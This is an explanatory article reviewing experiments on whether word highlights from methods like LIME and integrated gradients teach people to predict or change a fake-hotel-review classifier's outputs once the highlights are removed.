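# Highlighting salient input spans during training: does showing model evidence teach people how a text classifier reasons?

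## What is a highlighted explanation, and what counts as learning from it?

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. A highlighted explanation marks the words that weighed most in one of its decisions. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from hotel reviews. A guest describes a family weekend with rude staff and a dusty room, and warns other travellers off. A classifier built to tell genuine reviews from invented ones labels this one fake, and the highlighted words are "My" and "family", which few readers would have suspected. The question is whether someone who studies twenty reviews marked up in this way will understand the classifier any better when they see a twenty-first with no marks.

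Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) started the collection of reviews behind this example in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They took 400 five-star reviews of Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor and paid 400 online workers a dollar each to invent glowing reviews of the same hotels. Three student volunteers tried to tell the fake reviews from the genuine ones in a sample of 160 and got 62%, 57% and 53% right, where guessing gives 50%. The best classifier got nearly 90% right. One of the fakes begins "My husband and I stayed at the James Chicago Hotel for our anniversary", while a genuine review of that hotel mentions that the sights are within walking distance. A classifier can combine many small regularities of this kind. Readers mostly don't know these regularities, and highlights might teach them some.

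### A classifier made of word weights

Logistic regression, the easiest classifier to explain, gives each word in its vocabulary one fixed weight. In an invented example, "my" has a weight of +0.8 and "family" +0.6, both towards fake, while "location" has −0.5, towards genuine. All other words have zero weight, and there is no intercept (a constant that many models add to every score). A review containing each of these three words once scores 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.9. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns a score s into the probability that the review is fake, and the classifier labels the review fake if that probability is above one half.

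| Words left in the review | Score | Probability of "fake" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| my, family, location | 0.9 | 0.71 | fake |
| family, location | 0.1 | 0.52 | fake |
| location | −0.5 | 0.38 | genuine |

Highlights for this classifier can exactly match the sum it computed. They would mark "my" and "family" in the colour for fake, with "my" slightly stronger, and "location" in the colour for genuine. (Working classifiers usually multiply each weight by a number that depends on how often the word occurs in the review and how rare it is elsewhere, but the principle is the same.) *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) included logistic regression because explanations can be checked against the true contribution of every word.

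A single highlight still gives a reader little information. Deleting "my", the word with the most weight, does not change the label. A reader who concluded that "my" means fake would be right about the direction but would mispredict the label for any review in which words like "location" outweigh it. To predict the classifier's labels reliably, a reader has to know many weights roughly and add them up.

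### Where the highlights come from in a neural network

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has no such list of weights. Arora and colleagues adapted it to the hotel reviews, where it was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 87.8% for logistic regression. In BERT, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so any highlight on one of its predictions is an estimate. The procedure that produces the estimate is called an attribution method.

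*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. LIME makes many copies of the review with random words deleted, runs each copy through the classifier and records the probabilities. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original and keeping only a limited number of words. The linear model's weights become the highlights. This model resembles the three-word classifier above, but it is valid for only one review.

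The estimate can be rough if the program makes too few copies. Nguyen tested this on movie reviews by deleting words from the top of a ranking until a logistic regression classifier changed its label. With the exact ranking, this required deleting 4.5% of a review's words on average. With LIME's ranking, it required deleting 4.7% when LIME used 5,000 altered copies, and 17.5% when it used 500.

Integrated gradients needs access to the network itself. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when the input moves slightly, and it can mislead. Suppose the output rises in step with the input from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, a small nudge changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, even though the input plainly raised the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get round this by starting from a blank baseline,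 which for text is a set of all-zero word vectors. They move from there to the real input in small steps and average the gradients on the way. For input number i, with x the real input, x′ the baseline and F the model's output:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full credit. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The method returns 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5 for the invented classifier's score, with an empty review as the baseline. Both the baseline and the straight path are choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) catalogues variants that change one or both, and the highlighted features change with them.

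Attention weights are available without extra computation in many networks, which already use them to set how much each word's representation contributes to the next stage. Researchers dispute whether they explain anything. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared them with gradients and with the effect of deleting words, and found only weak agreement. They could also substitute very different attention weights and leave the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports their reply as saying that the substitute weights performed less reliably than the ones the network had learned. The reply keeps attention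 as possible evidence, but it does not address Sundararajan and colleagues' simpler objection that words can also influence the output by routes that bypass attention.

Which words a reader sees highlighted depends heavily on the method used to choose them. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared the top tenth of words under each method in a sentiment task. LIME and integrated gradients shared 16% of their words, and attention and integrated gradients shared 24%, while two random selections would share 10%. An experiment on highlights therefore tests the particular method used to make them.

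### Local and global, faithful and persuasive

All of these methods give local explanations, each of which accounts for one prediction on one input. A global explanation covers the patterns a model uses in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out this distinction in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. It hardly matters for logistic regression, because "my" has the same weight in every review. It matters a good deal to someone trying to learn BERT, because "family" may push one review towards fake and do little in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that are important locally may not be important globally. A reader who trains on local highlights has to infer the general patterns alone, from perhaps a couple of dozen examples. A list of the strongest words for each class gives the reader many of those patterns directly. Arora and colleagues took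 such a list for BERT from a linear imitation model, a word-weight model fitted to copy BERT's outputs, and gave it to people whose task was to edit reviews until the label changed.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. Ribeiro and colleagues give a good example of an explanation that was faithful but not plausible. Their classifier sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, and LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The highlights looked absurd because the classifier was relying on words unrelated to the topic. "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the messages used to fit the model, and 99% of those messages were in the atheism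 class.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the reverse case, a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, while learning nothing true about the classifier's computation. Better performance with highlights therefore doesn't prove that the highlights are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also think a strict yes-or-no standard of faithfulness is hopeless, since any simplified account loses something, and they argue for judging faithfulness by degree.

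In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much those degrees matter to learners, with 200 people. They used curves instead of text and simulated the classifier, so that they knew which stretch of each curve decided the label. The highlight overlapped with that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People predicted the label less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so slightly wrong highlights may be good enough. Even with fully faithful highlights, only some participants did much better than chance. Highlights stayed on screen throughout, so the experiment measured how well people can use them, but not what they would retain.

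### Predicting the model, and how highlights leak the answer

Baer's participants were simulating the model, which means predicting its output whether or not that output is correct. Simulation accuracy is the share of new inputs on which the guess matches the model. In the notation of Pruthi and colleagues, for a student S and a teacher model T,

A(f_S, f_T) = E_x[ 1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)} ]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, and E_x takes the average over test inputs. The true label appears nowhere in the formula. If a review is genuine and the classifier's label is fake, the right guess is "fake".

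A score like this can be high for reasons unrelated to understanding. A person who could spot every fake review would agree with an 88%-accurate classifier on 88% of reviews without knowing how it works. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, addressed this by balancing their examples between the model's correct and incorrect predictions, so that a person who knew only the true labels would score about 50%. Guesses can still match the model's predictions for other reasons. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used large language models in place of human readers, on test items balanced in the same way. With only the task description and class names, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets, which requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Any claim that highlights help people understand a classifier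 therefore needs a no-explanation control group that sees the same examples and predictions without the highlights.

If highlights stay visible at test, the more serious problem is leakage, where the highlights reveal the label. Someone who sees the invented review with "my" and "family" in the colour for fake and "location" in a paler shade of the colour for genuine can work out the label by comparing colours, without being able to read English. Pruthi and colleagues point out that even meaningless highlights would reveal every answer if they marked the first word for one class and the second word for the other.

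Real highlights are more informative than that, but they pose the same difficulty. Nguyen had people guess how a classifier labeled movie reviews in which some words were highlighted. They were right 85% of the time when the highlights were the most influential words, identified using LIME with 5,000 altered copies of each review, and 52% of the time when the highlighted words were random. A reader who sees "hilarious" highlighted and guesses "positive" has made a reasonable inference, but it relies on information supplied at that moment about that one prediction. It doesn't show how well the same reader would do on an unmarked review.

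Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for the leak. In their method, a program tries to guess the model's output from the explanation alone, and the explanation counts as leaking if the guess is right. They then measure how much explanations add to simulation accuracy in leaking and non-leaking cases separately, and average the two gains with equal weight. In an invented example, if 80 of 100 explanations leaked and raised accuracy by 30 points, and the other 20 did not leak and added nothing, the plain average gain would be 24 points and the adjusted gain would be 15. Hase and colleagues studied explanations written in sentences, and they did not regard leaking as a fault in itself. They estimated that human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

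Taking the explanations away at test is simpler and removes the direct leak, but in some set-ups explanations seen during training can still give away the answers. Poché and colleagues replaced class names with labels such as "Class_1" and gave explanations only with the training examples. A dummy explanation that only named the predicted class beat every concept-based method they tried (methods that describe a model's internal computations as human concepts), because the language models could use it to work out which class each label stood for. People who already know that the classes are "fake" and "genuine" don't need to work out what the labels mean.

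### Highlights on, highlights off

An experimenter can turn highlights on or off during people's training and, separately, during their test. Y(training, test) is their test performance under each combination.

| | Off at test | On at test |
|---|---|---|
| **Off in training** | Y(off, off): no-explanation control | Y(off, on): help at test only |
| **On in training** | Y(on, off): study with highlights, then lose them | Y(on, on): highlights throughout |

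The learning effect, Y(on, off) − Y(off, off), is the gain that remains after the highlights are removed. The assistance effect, Y(off, on) − Y(off, off), is the gain from seeing highlights during the test. Suppose the control group scores 55%, a group trained with highlights scores 58%, and a group shown highlights only at test scores 80%. The learning effect is then 3 percentage points and the assistance effect is 25. Later sections compare experiments by these two quantities.

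Many studies test too few of the cells to measure either learning or assistance. Baer and colleagues measured only Y(on, on), which combines the two. A February 2026 experiment, *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, did remove explanations at test. Participants saw two explained examples of a category and then judged six new cases unaided. But all four groups received some form of explanation in training, so the experiment can rank kinds of explanation but cannot show that any of them beats plain examples.

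An image experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) has better controls. One group trained with explanations, one without, and one with uninformative explanations, which helps separate the effect of the information in the marks from the effect of simply seeing marks. However, participants could reopen the five latest training examples during the test, so the result depends less on memory than it would in a strict on/off design.

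### Three different things to learn

Y must be a score on some task, and the hotel reviews allow three tasks. For one, a person might learn to predict the classifier's output, which is simulation as defined above.

People might learn to change the classifier's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed counterfactual simulation to test this, asking people to name what must change in an input to get a different prediction. Hase and Bansal turned it into a task that is easier to score, in which people predict the output for an input that someone else has altered. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies that version to language models' explanations. Changing the output can take less knowledge than predicting it. With the invented classifier, a reader who knows only that "my" and "family" point towards fake can delete both and flip the label without knowing how "location" weighs against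 them. Arora and colleagues argue that people doing their editing task may likewise pick up a few associations and use them well without grasping how all the factors combine.

People might instead learn to do the classifier's own job of telling real reviews from fake ones. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) gave people this task, in one version with the classifier's important words highlighted in the review. Being able to predict the classifier's output helps with this task only when the classifier is right. Someone who could copy the BERT model perfectly would judge about 90% of the reviews correctly, compared with about 60% for unaided people, but would repeat the model's mistakes on the other 10%.

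## What do people keep when the highlights are removed?

Arora and colleagues measured two of these abilities in one experiment with the hotel reviews, in a paper released in December 2021 and presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2022. People guessed a classifier's output and then tried to change it by editing the review. Highlights appeared in the training phase but not in the test phase. Each classifier had its own control group that saw no explanations, so the difference between groups in the test phase is the learning effect defined above.

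### A guess, then an edit

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of seven groups and later disqualified two for breaking the instructions, which left 173. Two groups worked with the logistic regression classifier and five with BERT. Everyone saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in a session of about 90 minutes.

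In the training phase, a participant read a review and guessed whether the classifier had labeled it genuine or fake. The screen then showed the label, the classifier's confidence (the probability it gave to that label) and, except in the control groups, the highlights. The participant then had three minutes to try to change the label by editing the review. A few seconds after each edit, the screen showed the updated prediction, confidence and highlights. In the researchers' illustration, changing "looked nice" to "were nice" in the review of the family weekend lowered the classifier's confidence by 1.3%, to 96.8%.

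Test reviews worked the same way as training reviews, but without highlights. Participants still learned the label after guessing and saw the confidence change as they edited. Someone who remembered nothing from training could therefore delete words one at a time and keep the deletions that changed the confidence.

Participants' edits had to leave the guest's experience unchanged. They could turn "My husband and I" into "We", but they could not add "The staff was unfriendly". The researchers threw out submissions that deleted half of the original words or rewrote nearly everything, and they checked the rest by hand. They screened people beforehand with two practice reviews and turned away anyone who guessed within five seconds or skipped the editing. Participants earned $20, plus 10 cents for every correct guess and 20 cents for every label they flipped.

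People made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so over 30 reviews each person saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts. The control groups could make these edits too, so any benefit from the highlights had to be in addition to what people could learn from editing.

Participants saw one test review after every two training reviews, up to a total of 20 training reviews. In an earlier prediction study by Hase and Bansal, all the training came first, and participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. Alternating training and testing eases that problem, but it means the average test score reflects what people knew after about 11 marked-up reviews. They might score higher after all 20.

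### Four ways to highlight, and a list

For logistic regression, the highlights showed the classifier's own word weights rather than estimates. If people learn little from them, the reason can't be that the highlights are unfaithful.

One BERT group saw highlights from LIME, another from integrated gradients, and two more from the linear imitation model. To build that model, the researchers downloaded about 13,700 more hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, because the original collection has only 1,600. They ran BERT on the new reviews and fitted the imitation model to BERT's outputs. They didn't need to know which new reviews were fake, because they wanted the model to copy BERT, including its mistakes.

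The imitation model agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews, but this figure may overstate how well it imitates BERT. Most TripAdvisor reviews are presumably genuine, and if BERT labeled a large majority of them genuine, a model could often agree with BERT without having learned much about which words affect BERT's labels.

One of the two imitation-model groups saw only the highlights. During the training phase, the other also saw a list of cue words, the 20 with the largest weights for each class.

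One drawback of the imitation model is that its highlights describe a different model from the one people were trying to learn. It gives each word a fixed weight, which will sometimes be wrong because BERT's response to a word depends on context. But fixed weights are also easier to learn, because a reader who meets "family" in four reviews sees it given the same weight each time.

### Guesses stayed close to chance

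No group given explanations differed reliably from its control group in simulation accuracy, the share of the classifier's labels that people guessed correctly. With logistic regression, the control group scored 53.1% and the group with highlights 54.5%. With BERT, the control group scored 57.1%, the LIME group 56.4% and the integrated-gradients group 56.6%. The group that saw the imitation model's highlights scored 60.5%, and the group that saw those highlights plus the cue words scored 55.7%.

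These figures pool all 30 guesses from training and test. Arora and colleagues could pool them because people guessed on each text before its highlights appeared, so the highlights could not reveal the answer. But pooling dilutes any later improvement with early guesses, the first of which everyone made before seeing any highlights. If the gain in accuracy from highlights rose steadily from zero to 6 points, the pooled average would show a gain of only 3.

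A gain of that size would have been hard to detect. The estimated effect of the logistic regression highlights was 2.3 points, with a 95% interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −2.1 to 6.7. For the imitation model's highlights, the estimate was 3.4 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 8.8. These results make a large improvement in prediction unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

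Arora and colleagues consider their negative result stronger than earlier ones because their participants could try out their own inputs, and because even a linear model, which researchers usually regard as easy to interpret, did not become easier to predict. The second reason is better. The linear model's highlights were exact, so the difficulty must be how much people had to learn from only twenty reviews. Being able to try out inputs did not help people predict the models much, since the control groups could do so and still scored only 53% and 57%.

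### Most editing gains faded at test

The editing task can detect smaller pieces of knowledge. With the invented classifier from the previous section, deleting "my" lowered the classifier's confidence by 19 points but did not change the label, so the edit would count as a failure if only flipped labels were measured. Arora and colleagues recorded both label flips and changes in confidence.

They estimated the effect of each explanation with a regression model:

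y = β₀ + β_treatment × x_treatment + α_cohort × x_cohort

Here y is the outcome, such as the reduction in confidence. The variable x_treatment is 1 for people who had a given explanation and 0 for the control group, so β_treatment is the gain over the control. The researchers divided participants into five cohorts and gave each cohort different test reviews. The α term accounts for differences in difficulty between these sets of reviews.

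The training and test reviews were not equally hard, so a group's raw scores in the two phases are weak evidence of what its members remembered and need to be compared with the control group's. The logistic regression control group, which never saw a highlight, flipped 8.2% of labels in training and 15.0% at test, while its average reduction in confidence fell from 8.0 points to 5.9. Perhaps more of the test reviews were close to the decision boundary, where a small reduction in confidence is enough to flip the label.

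The table gives the gain over the control group, measured in percentage points of confidence reduced. The last column is the gain at test divided by the gain in training.

| Classifier and explanation | Gain in training, highlights on | Gain at test, highlights off | 95% interval at test | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, its own weights | 13.8 | 2.9 | −0.2 to 6.0 | 21% |
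| BERT, LIME | −0.3 | −2.9 | −8.6 to 2.8 | no gain to keep |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 6.7 | 1.0 | −4.6 to 6.6 | 15% |
| BERT, imitation model's weights | 11.7 | 5.0 | −0.7 to 10.7 | 43% |
| BERT, imitation model's weights and cue words | 19.1 | 14.3 | 8.7 to 19.9 | 75% |

The shares are rough because each is a ratio of two noisy estimates. Even if the training gain were known exactly, the interval at test would give a surviving share of 46% to 104% for the cue-word group and −6% to 91% for the group with only the imitation model's highlights. For integrated gradients, the range is so wide that the 15% is almost uninformative. The flipped labels show a similar pattern, with surviving shares of 9%, 14%, 43% and 73% in the same order.

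The logistic regression group's flip rate fell the most when the highlights were removed. With highlights, its members flipped 36.7% of labels, more than four times the control group's rate. At test, without highlights, they flipped 16.0%, compared with 15.0% for the control group. Exact highlights work almost as editing instructions while they are visible, because the reader only has to rewrite the most strongly marked words. People can follow such instructions for twenty reviews without memorising them.

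The gain in training combines assistance from the highlights with any learning along the way. By the tenth training review, a participant had the highlights on that review and whatever they had learned from the previous nine. Separating assistance from learning would have required a group that saw highlights only at test, which the study did not include.

### Only the cue-word group clearly kept its gain

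The paper reports the logistic regression result differently in its text and its table of effects. In the text, Arora and colleagues report that people who had trained with the word weights lowered the classifier's confidence by 3.0 points more at test than the control group did, and they call the difference significant at the 0.05 level. In the table, the same effect is 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0 that includes zero, and they mark it as significant only at the looser 0.1 level. They still present it as one of the main findings in the abstract.

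The paper describes the imitation model's highlights as helping people at test as well as in training, but without the cue words their 5.0-point effect is also significant only at the 0.1 level. Both results are consistent with either a small learning effect or none.

The cue-word group's result is much firmer. Its interval starts at 8.7 points, and its members flipped 31.6% of test labels, against 12.4% in the control group. Arora and colleagues compared five explanations with control groups on five measures, so they could expect one or two of the 25 comparisons to pass the 0.05 level by chance. Chance could explain the gain from integrated gradients in training, where the interval runs from 0.7 to 12.6, but it is a poor explanation for the cue-word result, which is about five standard errors from zero.

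The two imitation-model groups differed only in whether they saw the list. At test, people who had seen it lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on average, compared with 14.9 points for people who had seen only the highlights. No group saw the list without the highlights, so it is unknown whether the highlights contributed to the larger reduction. The one clear case of learning in the experiment involved both highlights and a global explanation, and the global explanation may account for most of the effect.

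There are good reasons to expect what people learn from a list to last longer. A list states the general patterns outright, and it also shows readers what to add to a review. Highlights mainly show what to remove, because they can only mark words that are already there. With the list, someone who wants the invented classifier to label a review genuine can add a harmless mention of the location, even if the original never used the word.

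### People did follow the highlights

Participants did use the highlights, so ignoring them does not explain the weak results at test. For each review, Arora and colleagues took the 20% of words with the strongest highlights and counted how many edits fell on them. Random editing would have put about 20% of edits on these words, but roughly half of first edits fell there. The share of first deletions ranged from 42.5% for the imitation model's highlights to 56.8% for LIME, and the share of first substitutions from 43.0% for logistic regression to 67.2% for LIME. (The paper's text gives a range of about 45% to 55%, which is narrower than the range in its table.) Across all edits, the shares were lower, between 32% and 49%. Participants apparently tried the highlighted words early and then moved on to others.

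The LIME group followed its highlights most closely but was the only group that gained nothing even with the highlights on screen. LIME's highlights were a poorer guide to the model, since changing the words they marked lowered BERT's confidence less than changing words marked by integrated gradients or by the imitation model. A study that measured only whether people paid attention to highlights, or liked them, could easily have ranked LIME first.

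In the training phase, 17.1% of insertions and 21.2% of deletions in that group contained a cue word from the list. At test, without the list, the figures were 18.2% and 23.7%. People used the words about as often as before, which is the most direct evidence in the experiment that something carried over from training. However, Arora and colleagues do not report how often the control group, which never saw the list, edited the same words. This makes the figures harder to judge, because some cue words may be common ones that people would delete anyway.

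### A test a few minutes later

Thirty reviews in 90 minutes is three minutes per review, and each test review came straight after a training review, so the experiment measures what people keep for a few minutes. Researchers who study physical skills usually wait longer. According to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles*, they advocate testing retention after hours or days of rest, so that temporary effects of practice can wear off. Nobody knows whether the cue-word group could still have manipulated BERT the next day.

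*Deliberate Practice and Motor Learning Principles* describes a "guidance effect", in which learners come to rely on added feedback instead of the information in the task itself, and do worse once the feedback stops. The collapse in the logistic regression group looks similar, but a simpler explanation is that removing the highlights takes away useful information, which would lower performance on its own. If people had become dependent on the highlights, they should have ended up below the control group, which never had help. Only the LIME group did, by 2.9 points, and the interval for that difference comfortably includes zero.

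Alternating training with tests may itself have helped people learn. *Enhancing learning and retrieval of new information* (Yang, Potts and Shanks, 2018) reviews evidence that tests placed between periods of study improve the learning of whatever comes next. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning*, a study of how people learn categories, acknowledges that a test at the end of the first session may have strengthened what participants remembered later. In the hotel-review experiment, people could also learn from the test reviews as they did from training reviews without highlights, because they saw the true output and could go on experimenting.

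All seven groups took the same tests, so the extra teaching from those tests does not by itself favour the people who saw highlights. It could still change the gap between them and the control group. Frequent testing might widen the gap by helping people absorb the next set of highlights, or narrow it by teaching the control group so much that highlights add little. Comparing alternating phases with separate ones would settle this, but Arora and colleagues used only the alternating design.

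Participants may also have taken notes. They worked online, and the researchers describe nothing that would have prevented it. A list of 40 words is easy to copy or photograph, while the highlights on twenty reviews are not, so some of the 75% that the cue-word group kept may have been in notes rather than in memory. The bonus gave people little reason to take notes, since the group's advantage at test was worth about two extra flips, or 40 cents. Still, someone who finds a task hard may take notes without being paid to. Whether people used notes matters a good deal for a claim about learning, but hardly at all for a practical question such as whether a list of cue words would help a content moderator.

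These results also come from a single task, detecting fake reviews. Arora and colleagues chose it because people are bad at it and so have few preconceptions that could be mistaken for knowledge of the classifier. But the highlighted words were also unusually hard to make sense of. In a more familiar task, such as telling praise from complaint, people might remember the highlights better if the words fitted what they already believed, but they might also have less to learn.

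### Does changing an output show understanding?

Arora and colleagues recommend that later studies use editing tasks, mainly because editing revealed differences between explanations, while prediction did not. They argue that prediction is too hard after so few examples. Every group scored between 53% and 61%, so prediction accuracy may not be sensitive enough to show what people have learned.

That is a fair complaint about prediction, but a measure can separate groups without measuring understanding. The doubt is more serious here because people see the classifier's confidence as they edit, so they can lower it by trial and error with no theory of how the classifier works. The BERT control group lowered it by 9.2 points at test with no explanation at any stage. Remembering cue words speeds up this search by giving people better words to try. The first edit on each test review would be a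 cleaner measure, since people make it before they get any feedback on their changes. The counterfactual simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed is closer to this first-edit measure.

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, treat understanding a system as a set of abilities, arranged from less to more demanding: recognizing what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting it, intervening on the system or explaining it (these two share a level), and designing such a system. Predicting means working out the output from an input, while intervening means starting with a desired output and finding a change that would produce it, which typically requires knowing which features matter. The hotel-review participants were doing much the same thing as the job applicant in one of the paper's examples,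 who tailors an application to a ranking system by including details known to be influential.

On this scheme, editing should be harder than guessing, but the cue-word group did better than its control at editing and no better at guessing. Speith and colleagues note that someone can have an ability higher up the scale without having those below it, and that the situation affects how demanding each ability is. Here the situation made editing easier, because people already knew the label when they started, so they knew which half of the list to remove and which half to add. When they guessed, they didn't know the label and got no feedback until they had answered.

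Buschmeier and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, make a simpler distinction between "enabledness", which is knowing how to do something, and "comprehension", which is knowing that something is the case. The cue-word group clearly gained some know-how. Its members must also have known a few facts, such as that a particular word pushes BERT towards "fake", but they need not have known why. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024), which also took its important words from logistic regression, notes that learning which features matter sometimes leaves people confused. That confusion would not necessarily stop an editor from deleting the right word.

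The editing result is good evidence that people had usable knowledge about particular words, but weak evidence that they could predict how BERT would classify a new review. When asked to make those predictions, the same people did no better than the control group.

### No replication so far

No replication of the editing experiment appears to have been published from 2023 to 2026, and the related studies from those years mostly measure prediction. *I-CEE* (2023), a project on explaining image classifiers to people with different levels of expertise, cites Arora and colleagues in support of simulation accuracy, the measure on which Arora's groups did not differ. Baer and colleagues also used prediction in their experiment with curves, with 20 training trials followed by a separate block of 20 test trials. In the human test from *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised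 Concept Discovery* (2025), participants could see an explanation while they predicted a text classifier's output, so their scores do not measure what they would have kept without it.

Poché and colleagues also tested a condition much like highlighting, in which the learning examples had a score for each word and the test examples had no scores. But their language models seemed to answer largely from prior knowledge of the task, so the result is doubtful evidence about human memory.

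The closest human study is *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023). Participants studied reviews with a model's decisions, then predicted its decisions on other reviews. They next studied examples with explanations and made a second round of predictions without them. Three groups saw the same reviews, each with a different kind of explanation. Accuracy was very similar in both rounds, and the researchers conclude that the explanations generally did not help. Because every group received explanations, any improvement could have come from practice alone, but explanations and practice together produced almost no change. This matches the flat guessing scores in the hotel-review experiment. It doesn't bear on the cue-word result, because participants didn't have to change the model's output.

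## Can people predict a classifier after studying highlighted examples?

Hase and Bansal found in 2020, before Arora and colleagues did, that explanations leave people's guesses about a classifier almost unchanged. They tested 32 undergraduates in person, paying them $15 an hour. All the students had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten did a second session with different data and a different kind of explanation, and after a few exclusions the study had 39 tests and 2,166 answers. Hase and Bansal say no earlier study had compared examples with explanations to the same examples without them.

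Some sessions used single sentences from film reviews, which a neural network labeled positive or negative with 81% accuracy. The others used tabular records of individuals, from which a second network predicted with 83% accuracy whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

### Study, predict, study again, predict again

The forward test had four stages:

1. Students studied 16 examples with the true label and the network's prediction, but no explanation.
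2. They predicted the network's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had. They could not look back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, which now came with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the same new inputs again, with no explanations on screen.

The change in accuracy from stage 2 to stage 4 is a before-and-after estimate of the learning effect.

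In the counterfactual test, students saw a sentence, its true label, the network's prediction and an altered version of the sentence, then predicted the network's output for the altered version. They then repeated the same items with an explanation of the original prediction on screen. Students had nothing to memorise, and the explanation could not directly reveal the answer for the altered sentence because it was about the original one.

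Hase and Bansal balanced both tests so that the network was wrong on half of the inputs. In the counterfactual test, half of the alterations changed the network's prediction, so a person who always answered "same as before" would score 50%.

Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed five words with their weights and a total, rather than using coloured text. Anchor gave a rule, such as that the prediction is very likely to stay the same if a certain word is present. The decision-boundary method showed a series of edits that ended in a different prediction. The prototype method used a specially built classifier that labels a sentence by finding the most similar stored example. Students saw that example and a few word scores. The composite explanation combined all four.

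One counterfactual item changed "sucks" to "bothers" in the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." It kept "funny" and "moment", which LIME had marked as the main positive words. Of the six students given LIME or prototype explanations, three correctly predicted before seeing the explanation that the label would stay positive, and five did afterwards.

LIME was less useful for the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The altered version replaced three words with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", and the network's label changed to negative. LIME had listed all three original words, but with weights below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, so a reader of the list had no reason to expect that changing them would matter. Across all methods, only seven of 13 students got this item right after seeing an explanation.

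### Most of the gains came with explanations on screen

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins. The first two columns combine the forward and counterfactual tests, and the last two combine text and tabular data.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
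| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Of the 20 results, only those for LIME on tabular data and prototypes in the counterfactual test are clearly above zero. With 20 comparisons at the 0.05 level, chance alone would produce about one significant result. On text, LIME's effect could range from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 10.6.

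Hase and Bansal do not report separate forward-test results for text, the case closest to studying highlighted reviews and then losing the highlights. Averaged equally over the five methods, the gain was 0.2 points in the forward test, where the explanations were gone, and 6.1 points in the counterfactual test, where students could still see them. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when they appear beside the input. The comparison between the two tests is only suggestive because they also differ in difficulty, with students starting at about 70% in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual one.

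The students had trouble remembering what they had studied, which is consistent with the gap between the two tests, but 16 examples may also have been too few to learn much from.

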